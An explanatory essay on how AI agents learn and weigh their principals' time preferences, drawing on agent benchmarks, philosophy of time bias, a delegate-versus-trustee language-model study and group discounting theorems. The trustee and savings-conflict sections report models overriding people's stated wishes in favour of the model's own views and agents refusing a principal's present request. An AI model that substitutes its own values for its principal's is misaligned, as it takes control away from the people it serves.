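Microsoft also reports that the models combined a good outcome with a careful process in more than half of the scheduling tasks, and that Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90 per cent. An outcome counts as good if it scores at least 0.5, so these rates can be consistent with average scores below 0.5. If three free slots are evenly spaced in value, the middle one scores 0.5, so many of the good outcomes may have been compromises. The rates and averages may also come from different prompts.

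The agents did much worse when they had to buy something. Each knew the highest price its user would pay, and the seller's opening price was higher. The agents usually reached a deal, but at a price that gave the seller almost all of the possible gain. GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor bargained properly in 95 per cent of these tasks. The other three models bargained diligently and still got a poor price in about 90 per cent of them.

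A developer can check whether an agent doesn't know a preference or fails to act on it by stating the preference in the prompt. If an agent told "ten years of use" then buys the durable machine, it only lacked that information, and asking would have fixed the problem. If it still buys the cheap one, asking more questions won't help. Both problems appeared in the tests described earlier. Most models followed a discount rate once it was in the prompt, but a small Qwen model often ignored a stated deadline.

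SocialReasoning-Bench is relevant to time horizons only by analogy. All of its time slots are on the same day, and a user may prefer ten o'clock to four because they think better in the morning. That preference doesn't show how they weigh this week against next month. A closer test would spread the slots over two weeks and give no value to any slot after a deadline.

### Losing track of the date

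An agent can also know the right horizon but count it from the wrong day. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2026) finds that agents assume by default that nothing has changed between messages, however much time has passed. Suppose an agent reports that the durable washing machine is in stock at $700, and the principal replies "buy it". The agent can place the order if the reply comes a minute later, but it should check the price again if the reply comes three weeks later.

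Cheng and colleagues built a dataset called TicToc from 76 scenarios, varying the time between messages. They asked people whether the agent should call a tool, for example to look something up again, or answer directly, and compared the models' choices with theirs. Even when the messages carried timestamps, no model scored above 65 per cent on the researchers' normalised measure of agreement. Models sometimes relied on stale information and sometimes repeated checks they didn't need. Extra instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, but training aimed at the problem looked more promising.

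Learning the principal's discount rate wouldn't fix this fault, because an agent that skips the price check isn't treating the principal as impatient. But the same fault could make an agent act on the wrong horizon even after it has learned the right one. If a principal says in December 2026 that they will need a house deposit in two years, then by June 2028 they need it in six months. An agent that stored only the words "in two years" might still act as if the purchase were two years away. Storing the date, December 2028, prevents this as long as the agent also checks today's date.

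### Code that has to survive the next change

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a fresh copy of a project that human developers wrote, and discard the agent's work after the test. An agent can therefore score well with code that would cause problems a month later. Two benchmarks from 2026 make agents continue working on code they wrote earlier.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reconstructed 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the project developers' code for the earlier tasks and once from its own. The instructions and tests are the same, so the difference in success measures the effect of inheriting its own work instead of the developers'.

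Across five coding systems, each with two language models, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own code. The gap grew to 14 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

Most of the damage came from incorrect code rather than untidy code. Two-thirds of the projects that agents inherited from their own previous work already failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9 per cent of the tasks that began with such code ended with every test passing. In one sequence, an agent's first change handled some input incorrectly. The agent reused the faulty logic in the second task and failed, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

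The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task by accident. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1.

These results are direct evidence of the problems an agent's work can cause later, but they don't show that agents sacrifice later results for immediate success. The agents couldn't see the tests they failed, and much of the code that caused trouble later hadn't worked in the first place.

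The results also cast some doubt on the earlier example, in which the quick fix made every later change two hours slower. Pan and colleagues found no such penalty in the success rate when the code worked. But they followed the code for only three tasks, and the developers' changes were small, typically 17 lines in one file. A penalty could take dozens of changes to build up. Agents also did the later tasks, and a human colleague might struggle with code that an agent handles easily.

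*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests for this slower kind of decay by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the specification changes. One program searches code for text patterns, and its whole design has to change when the specification also requires it to recognise the code's structure. According to the paper, a program can become harder to extend while the share of tests it passes stays level, so a benchmark that only counts passed tests can miss the problem.

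Neither design tests whether an agent writes code differently when it expects the code to last. A developer could test this by giving an agent the same task twice, once for a script that will run once on Friday and once for a system that a team will maintain for five years. If both versions are equally easy to extend, either the agent is ignoring the horizon or good structure takes so little extra effort that it always provides it. Comparing how long each version took to write would help distinguish these explanations.

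## When present and later wishes conflict, or several people share one agent

The methods described so far assume that the principal has one time horizon, which an agent could learn with enough data or good questions. A present-biased principal doesn't have a single horizon. For example, the principal in the first section, with a β of 0.8 and a monthly δ of 0.99, planned to wait an extra month for $110 but wanted the $100 when it came due.

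Both wishes are sincere. The agent could know β and δ exactly and would still have to decide which wish has authority.

Some changes of mind come from new information rather than a conflict of this kind. If the principal wants the money early because the car broke down, the agent should follow the new request, since the earlier plan was made without knowing about the breakdown.

### The wish now, the earlier plan and the considered wish

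Suppose a principal tells an agent in January to save $300 a month for a house deposit and not to let them touch the money. In June, with nothing else changed, they ask to spend $900 of it on a festival.

One reason to follow the June request is that it is what the principal wants now, and the money is theirs. An agent that refuses is taking control of an adult's savings because of an old message. But an agent that follows every new wish can leave the principal worse off by the standards of all those wishes. Suppose the principal above starts out due to receive the $100. They would pay a $5 fee to swap it for the $110 and another $5 to swap back, leaving them with the original $100 less $10 in fees.

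The January plan has the advantage that the principal made it months before the festival, so present bias didn't favour the festival over the house. But the plan still gave extra weight to January, and it may have left most of the saving to later months. A principal can also become less patient after making a plan. In the Oregon surveys described earlier, changes in patience accounted for most of the inconsistency between students' plans and their later choices.

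The agent could instead follow the wish that the principal would endorse on reflection, when calm and well informed. This takes both earlier wishes into account, and it needn't favour the house, since a person may reflect and conclude that they have been saving too much. But the agent has to predict the result of reflection that hasn't happened. Nobody can check that prediction, so the agent can easily substitute its own opinion about festivals for the principal's.

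An agent can reduce the guesswork by asking in advance how the principal wants it to handle such conflicts. One possible rule is a notice period. If the principal must choose between the $100 and the $110 a month before the $100 is due, the two are worth 79.2 and 86.2 to them, so they choose to wait. When the $100 comes due, that decision is only a month old rather than a year old, and temptation hasn't affected it. Real temptation may last hours rather than a month, in which case a day's notice might be enough. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, and the principal should be able to change it, also with notice.

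### Is it irrational to care less about later times?

If impatience were a mistake, an agent would have a reason to side with the more patient wish, but philosophers disagree about whether it is. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) reviews the arguments about near bias, a preference for having pleasures soon and pains late. The dispute is about time preference itself, setting aside any doubt that a later pleasure will arrive.

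The oldest objection to discounting later experiences is that a date is an arbitrary reason to care less about them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a smaller good now should not outweigh a greater one later merely because it comes first. The objection depends on the premise that rational preferences need reasons. David Hume thought that basic desires need none, so on his view caring less about next year is no more irrational than caring less about opera.

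Podgorski tests the objection with a character called Garfield, who would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over one with anaesthetic on a Monday, purely because he dislikes pain on Mondays. Garfield seems irrational, but anyone who explains this by saying that preferences need reasons must reject Hume's view and several popular related views, including some theories on which getting what one wants is itself good for a person.

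Another objection is that near bias is imprudent, because near-biased people give up more total well-being for less. Podgorski points out that if this means rational people must always put their own overall interest first, it wrongly implies that sacrifices for other people or for art are irrational. If it means only that people must give their own interest some weight, near-biased people already do.

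Some philosophers defend near bias. Derek Parfit, Jeff McMahan and Richard Pettigrew hold that a person's concern for a future self may reasonably depend on how many memories, values and intentions they share. People usually share fewer of these with the person they will be in thirty years than with the person they will be next week. But the connection doesn't always weaken with time. A student may be about to go through a phase of extreme socialism and then return to their current views, in which case they have more in common with the later self than with the nearer one.

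Podgorski also doubts that weaker connections justify caring less about pain. In his example, Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that removes his memories and changes his personality for a day. The operation takes one hour if he has it before taking the pill, or two hours if he has it while the pill is working. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation, even though he should choose the two-hour one if weak connections reduced the importance of pain enough.

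A more technical argument holds that anyone who could end up paying to make a trade and then paying again to undo it, like the principal with the two $5 fees, is irrational. Among people who discount in the same way every day, only exponential discounters are safe from such losses.

Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden reply that such a person is not irrational, because they never control both trades at once. Someone who could settle both at the start would make the first and refuse the second. But an AI agent that manages the account handles both trades and can remember the first when the principal requests the second. It can point out that the two together only lose money, which is true by both the principal's earlier and later standards. It can do this without deciding whether near bias is rational.

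These arguments give an agent little authority to correct consistent impatience. A principal who always discounts at 30 per cent a year never pays to undo earlier trades, and the remaining objections to their impatience rest on disputed views about what rationality requires. If a principal's preferences reverse over time, the agent has better grounds for raising a concern, but not for refusing to act.

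### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have a similar dispute about representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes for what the trustee thinks is in their interest. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) vote for each of them on policy proposals. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it worked as follows:

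1. It rated how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six consecutive five-year periods.
2. A formula multiplied the rating for each period by α^t, where t runs from 0 for the first five years to 5 for the last, and added up the results.
3. The vote went to the option with the higher total.

Suppose a model rates a yes vote on a carbon tax at 40, 45, 55, 65, 70 and 75 over six periods, and a no vote at 60, 58, 52, 48, 45 and 42. With α = 1, every period counts equally and yes wins by 350 to 305. With α = 0.5, equivalent to a discount rate of about 15 per cent a year, no wins by 112 to 91. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term rating for each option, and averaged the results of the two.

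On five topics where experts largely agree (climate change, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination), trustees that emphasised the long term usually voted with the experts more often than delegates did. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent of the imaginary voters to nearly all. GPT-4o mini was an exception, mainly because its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording of the proposal.

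On contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the trustees moved towards the position that the model took when nobody told it whom it was voting for. The share of votes that matched this default rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration went from 59 to 92 per cent. The change was much larger for some voters than for others:

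| Imaginary voters | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On both kinds of topic, the trustee may simply have voted for the model's own opinion. Every model's default agreed with the experts on all five consensus topics, so voting this way would have made the trustee look wise on those topics and biased on the others. Testing whether weighing the long term improves judgment would require topics on which the experts agree and the model's default is wrong.

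The study also can't show whether the trustees served anyone's interests, because the voters were imaginary. And moving from delegate to trustee changes the task as well as the horizon, since predicting a vote differs from estimating a person's welfare. Newer models may behave differently.

The worry about paternalism is that a trustee can override people while appearing to care about their future. Fulay and colleagues add that if many people used trustees built on a few models, the companies behind those models would gain a great deal of influence. They respond to the worry about paternalism by noting that a trustee may keep someone from a poor decision, and that a delegate can also harm people by echoing what they want to hear. They also say that an AI system that defers less to its users should tell them so.

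That disclosure matters most when the agent's estimate of welfare depends on values. If a principal wants a house deposit but asks for an investment that will probably lose it, they and the agent disagree only about the means, and the agent's judgment can help if it explains itself. If the principal would rather have the festival than the house, the agent has no expert consensus to draw on. In the simulated lifetime of financial advice in the section on investing, GPT-5.2 recommended more saving than almost anyone's stated wishes would justify, which shows how easily a model can slip from judging means to judging values.

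### Why engagement misreads people

An agent may try to avoid paternalism by learning from what the principal does. Most online platforms decide what to show in this way. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why this can fail even if the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

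In their model, a user with an impulsive side and a thoughtful side goes through items such as posts or videos one at a time. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability q. Each item appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, and when it does, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. An item is worth v while the thoughtful side is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time each item takes would be worth W elsewhere.

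On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and then sees another p/(1 − p) on impulse. The expected length of a visit and its value to the thoughtful side are therefore

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform sees the length but not the value. Here are some illustrative cases, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average length | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
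| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.84 | No visit | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot distinguish the second row from the third, although the user gains in one and loses in the other. In the last row, the user's thoughtful side expects the visit to be worth −0.25, so the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how tempting its content is, the setting that maximises the length of visits leaves the user with a value of zero. Engagement would rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

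Temptation isn't always harmful. If more tempting items are also more worthwhile, engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge. The platform can't locate that point from visit length alone, so it needs other evidence.

The model applies to any agent that treats acceptance as success. A shopping assistant that learns which suggestions its principal buys late at night will make more like them. A partial remedy is to rely more on requests the principal makes in advance. The model assumes that the thoughtful side controls whether to visit at all, so these requests should reflect the principal's considered wishes better than what they accept once the offers are in front of them.

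The model is not backed by data. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the thoughtful side has authority, treating its preferences as the person's real ones. Someone who thinks an impulsive evening is part of a good life would calculate the value differently.

### Asking for feedback afterwards

Another response is to train the agent on hindsight feedback, the ratings people give a recommendation after seeing its consequences. In the table above, people who rated their visit the next morning could tell the second row from the third. Later ratings can reward an agent for having helped, rather than for sounding helpful when it gave the advice. Zhang, Knox and Choi applied this idea over a shorter span by continuing a conversation before scoring a reply.

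The consequences of long-term advice arrive too late for raters to judge them directly. A developer can't wait thirty years to learn whether a pension recommendation was good, and would have to show raters a simulated outcome instead. The ratings would then be only as good as the simulation. Luck would also affect the ratings, because a reckless investment that happened to pay off will get a high one. Raters would therefore have to see the range of outcomes possible when the agent gave its advice.

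Judging choices in hindsight also gives authority to the later self, who isn't neutral. People prefer their suffering to be in the past, as Podgorski notes, and may think little of it once it is over. A retiree with a large pension may rate thirty years of strict saving highly because the sacrifices are over and the pension is still to be spent. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to recommend too much saving. Asking for ratings both during and after the sacrifice would make the bias easier to see.

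### What Anthropic tells its models

The instructions developers train a model on also influence whose wishes it follows. In the instructions it trains Claude on, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, their deeper goals and the standards they take for granted, as well as their autonomy and wellbeing. Attending to wellbeing includes giving "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" and not only to their immediate interests.

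Askell and colleagues consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Askell and colleagues also write that technology can easily serve people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, and that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

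When a user's present and later wishes about their own affairs conflict, the document leans towards the present wish. Users have a right to make decisions within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. The document describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

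In the festival case, this suggests that Claude should mention the January plan and then release the money. But in January the principal explicitly told Claude not to let them touch it, and respect for autonomy could support following either instruction. The passages on wellbeing and autonomy call for judgment and don't set a discount rate or a fixed order between earlier and later wishes. A developer who builds a savings agent on Claude should therefore write a rule for such conflicts and tell users what it is.

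### An agent can change the patience it measures

An agent may partly shape the wishes its principal expresses. *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) reports a series of experiments by Yuanyuan Li and four colleagues. In one, people imagined booking a holiday and asked either a human specialist or a chatbot for advice. Both groups waited 20 seconds for a reply, and during the wait the researchers offered them a rebate of either $30 now or $35 in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot were more likely to take the $30, and said that four weeks felt further away.

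The researchers think people associate computers with speed, which makes their own sense of time run faster, so a coming delay feels longer. Several of their other experiments support this. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the program was taking extra time to give a good recommendation. It also disappeared when the advice arrived instantly, but persisted when people had to wait 15 seconds.

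The difference between human and computer advisers disappeared again when a phone rebate was due on a calendar date, such as 17 October, instead of in "one month". Dates make people more patient in general, as the section on questionnaires explained. An agent can therefore ask about "$35 on 17 October" with no extra effort. It should also ask before it starts a slow search, not while the principal is waiting for the results.

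People who had waited for a computer were more likely to prefer a smaller weekly food benefit for fifteen weeks over a larger one for nine. When they chose a car loan, they preferred a shorter one with higher monthly payments. Both choices fit the idea that periods of time felt longer, which makes a series of benefits more attractive and a series of payments less so, and "more impatient" isn't quite the right description of that effect.

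The researchers also found that borrowers on LendingTree, an online platform where an algorithm selects the offers, took shorter car loans than the industry average in the third quarter of 2022, after adjusting for credit scores. This is weak evidence, because people who use such platforms may already be keener to clear their debts. The experiments mostly involved imagined purchases, and Petrova doesn't give the size of the effects. Even so, the experiments give an agent reason to suspect that an answer about patience may depend on how and when it asked.

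### Why a group's choices reverse

When two people share an agent, it has to combine two time horizons. Partners in a couple often have different horizons for good reasons. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50 per cent longer than he will, because women live longer and tend to marry older men. She will therefore need their savings for longer, however patient either of them is.

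Combining two people's discount rates can produce present bias that neither person has. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 a day and Patience has one of 0.8. They get the same satisfaction from anything they share, and choose whatever gives them the larger total. Ten units today are worth 10 to each of them, or 20 in total. Fifteen units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8), or 19.5, so they take the ten today. If both options come a day later, the ten units are worth 13 in total and the fifteen are worth 13.35, so they plan to wait for the fifteen. When the day comes, they will change their minds and take the ten.

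The reason is that the less patient person's weights shrink faster. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to one partner who discounts at 1 per cent a year and another who discounts at 10 per cent, both compounded continuously. The couple's effective rate over t years is the single rate that gives the same weight as the average of the two:

effective rate = −ln((e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.10t)) / 2) / t

| Delay | Weight for the 1% partner | Weight for the 10% partner | Average | Effective rate |
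|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.947 | 5.4% |
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.636 | 4.5% |
| 20 years | 0.819 | 0.135 | 0.477 | 3.7% |
| 50 years | 0.607 | 0.007 | 0.307 | 2.4% |

If one partner discounts at 1 per cent a year and the other at 10, the agent's effective rate over one year is close to the average of the two. Over fifty years, the partner who discounts at 10 per cent hardly cares what happens, so the other partner's preferences determine the agent's choice. The agent would choose $100 today over $104 next year. But it would plan to take $104 in twenty-one years over $100 in twenty, then reverse that plan when the twentieth year came.

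An agent that fits one discount function to a couple's spending from a joint bank account could mistake the effect of combining two people's preferences for a personal weakness, present bias, and suggest locking up their savings. Jackson and Yariv show that when many people have discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of their discount functions is exactly the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay.

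Taking a different kind of average doesn't solve the problem. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The members share one stream of outcomes over time.
- Each member is consistent and discounts exponentially, and their discount factors may differ.
- A smooth utility function represents the group's choices.
- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.

Under these conditions, the group's choices can be consistent over time only if they always follow the preferences of one member (or of several members with identical preferences). Economists call such a member a dictator, even if the others are happy with the arrangement.

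Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose payments for others who discounted the future differently. About three-quarters of these planners made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. People who want to be fair to everyone therefore run into the problem in practice.

### Shifting the weights over time

Millner and Heal (2018) point out in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that the theorem's definition of consistency includes the assumption that the group ranks future outcomes by the same rule at every date. If the rule can change over time, a group can stick to its plans without a dictator. The agent must shrink each member's weight at that member's own discount rate, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

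For the couple who start with equal weights, the 1 per cent partner would have 71 per cent of the say after ten years and 86 per cent after twenty. With the year-twenty weights, the agent values $104 a year later at about $101.70, so it waits, as it had planned.

Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to giving both partners constant weights over their whole lives, though it looks unfair to the 10 per cent partner, who has little influence left. The impatient partner cared most about the early years and had the most influence on how the couple lived then. Restoring equal weights in year twenty would give that partner the early spending and then half the say over what the patient partner saved.

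The argument is convincing if both partners accepted the bargain at the start and still discount as they did then. It is weaker if the impatient partner has since become more patient or didn't understand the arrangement. A partner who is still impatient in year twenty will want money soon as strongly as before, and the agent will have to explain the arrangement to them.

### What a shared agent has to remember

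Programs that learn from rewards usually have a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the present situation and the action taken. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves that no Markovian reward can combine objectives with different discount factors if the program must also keep to its plans, follow the standard rules for choice under risk, and treat two options as equal whenever they are equal under every objective.

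His example is one person with two objectives. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the discounted values gives:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the table will look the same, so the program will postpone the work again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

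Millner and Heal describe the solution. After each day, the program multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor, so on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3, or 2.68, so the program starts work. It only has to store one extra number for each objective.

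A shared assistant that keeps no memory between conversations doesn't have these numbers. It will treat every request for early spending as the first, so the couple will keep putting off saving.

A program with perfect memory always keeps to its plans, so the first day's preferences govern it for ever, a drawback Pitis also discusses. He proposes letting old weights fade by mixing each day's inherited weights with fresh ones. In a variation of the example, the person gradually comes to prefer playing about one day in ten. With no memory, the program plays for five days before it settles into that pattern. With perfect memory, it plays once and then works for ever, despite the person's new preference. When it keeps 90 per cent of the old weights each day, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, that plan is worth 3.105, compared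 with 3.200 for perfect memory and 2.635 for none.

The same compromise could help the person who saved for a house in January and wanted the festival in June. The agent would give the January plan a lot of weight in February and less each month after that, unless the principal renewed it. How fast the weight should fall is a question about values, so the principal should set the rate.

### Separate accounts, bargains and a named decider

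The simplest way to avoid combining time horizons is to divide what the agent manages. If the couple can have $100 now or $104 in a year and can split the sum, the impatient partner can take $50 now and the patient one $52 in a year. Each gets what they prefer, and the agent applies each partner's own discount rate to their share. The partners can also trade. If the patient one lends to the impatient one at 5 per cent, both gain by their own standards, because the interest rate is above the patient partner's discount rate of 1 per cent and below the impatient partner's rate of 10 per cent.

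A couple can't divide a house or a family holiday in this way, so they need a joint plan. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups without a dictator must either commit themselves to their plans or expect to reverse them. The partners could bargain once over how much to save and for how long, then tell the agent to change the plan only if both agree or if a listed event happens, such as a job loss. This protects the plan from a passing wish, but it also lets each partner veto changes the other badly needs. A review date, on which the old plan lapses unless both renew it, would limit that power.

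Firms and other larger groups often vote, but voting can fail in another way. Suppose three partners in a firm have annual discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and must choose one of three plans for paying out profits. The last three columns give the value of each plan to each partner, in thousands of dollars.

| Plan | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | Partner at 0.5 | Partner at 0.7 | Partner at 0.9 |
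|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 164 | 78 | 200 | 253.0 | 316.6 | 396.2 |
| B | 148 | 100 | 200 | 248.0 | 316.0 | 400.0 |
| C | 100 | 240 | 100 | 245.0 | 317.0 | 397.0 |

Two of the three partners prefer plan A to plan B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A majority will want to replace whichever plan the agent adopts, and the result depends on the order in which the agent puts the plans to a vote. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles arise under any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator, unless the range of plans is severely restricted. An agent that runs the vote should agree on the order with the partners beforehand.

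A group can also name one person to decide. That person is a dictator in the theorem's sense, but the arrangement can be fair if different people decide different things, such as one partner handling the pension and the other holidays. Plans stay consistent as long as the named person is consistent, and the agent knows whose answers to collect. The others should still tell the decider when they will need the money, because a patient decider can easily overlook a partner who has to pay for a course in September.

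If the group hasn't chosen any of these arrangements, the agent's default behavior will determine how much control each person has. An agent that acts on the latest message gives control to whoever writes last, and one that learns from purchases gives more influence to whoever shops most. When two partners' requests conflict, the agent should show both the same options with the same dates, and keep the money where either choice remains possible until they agree.
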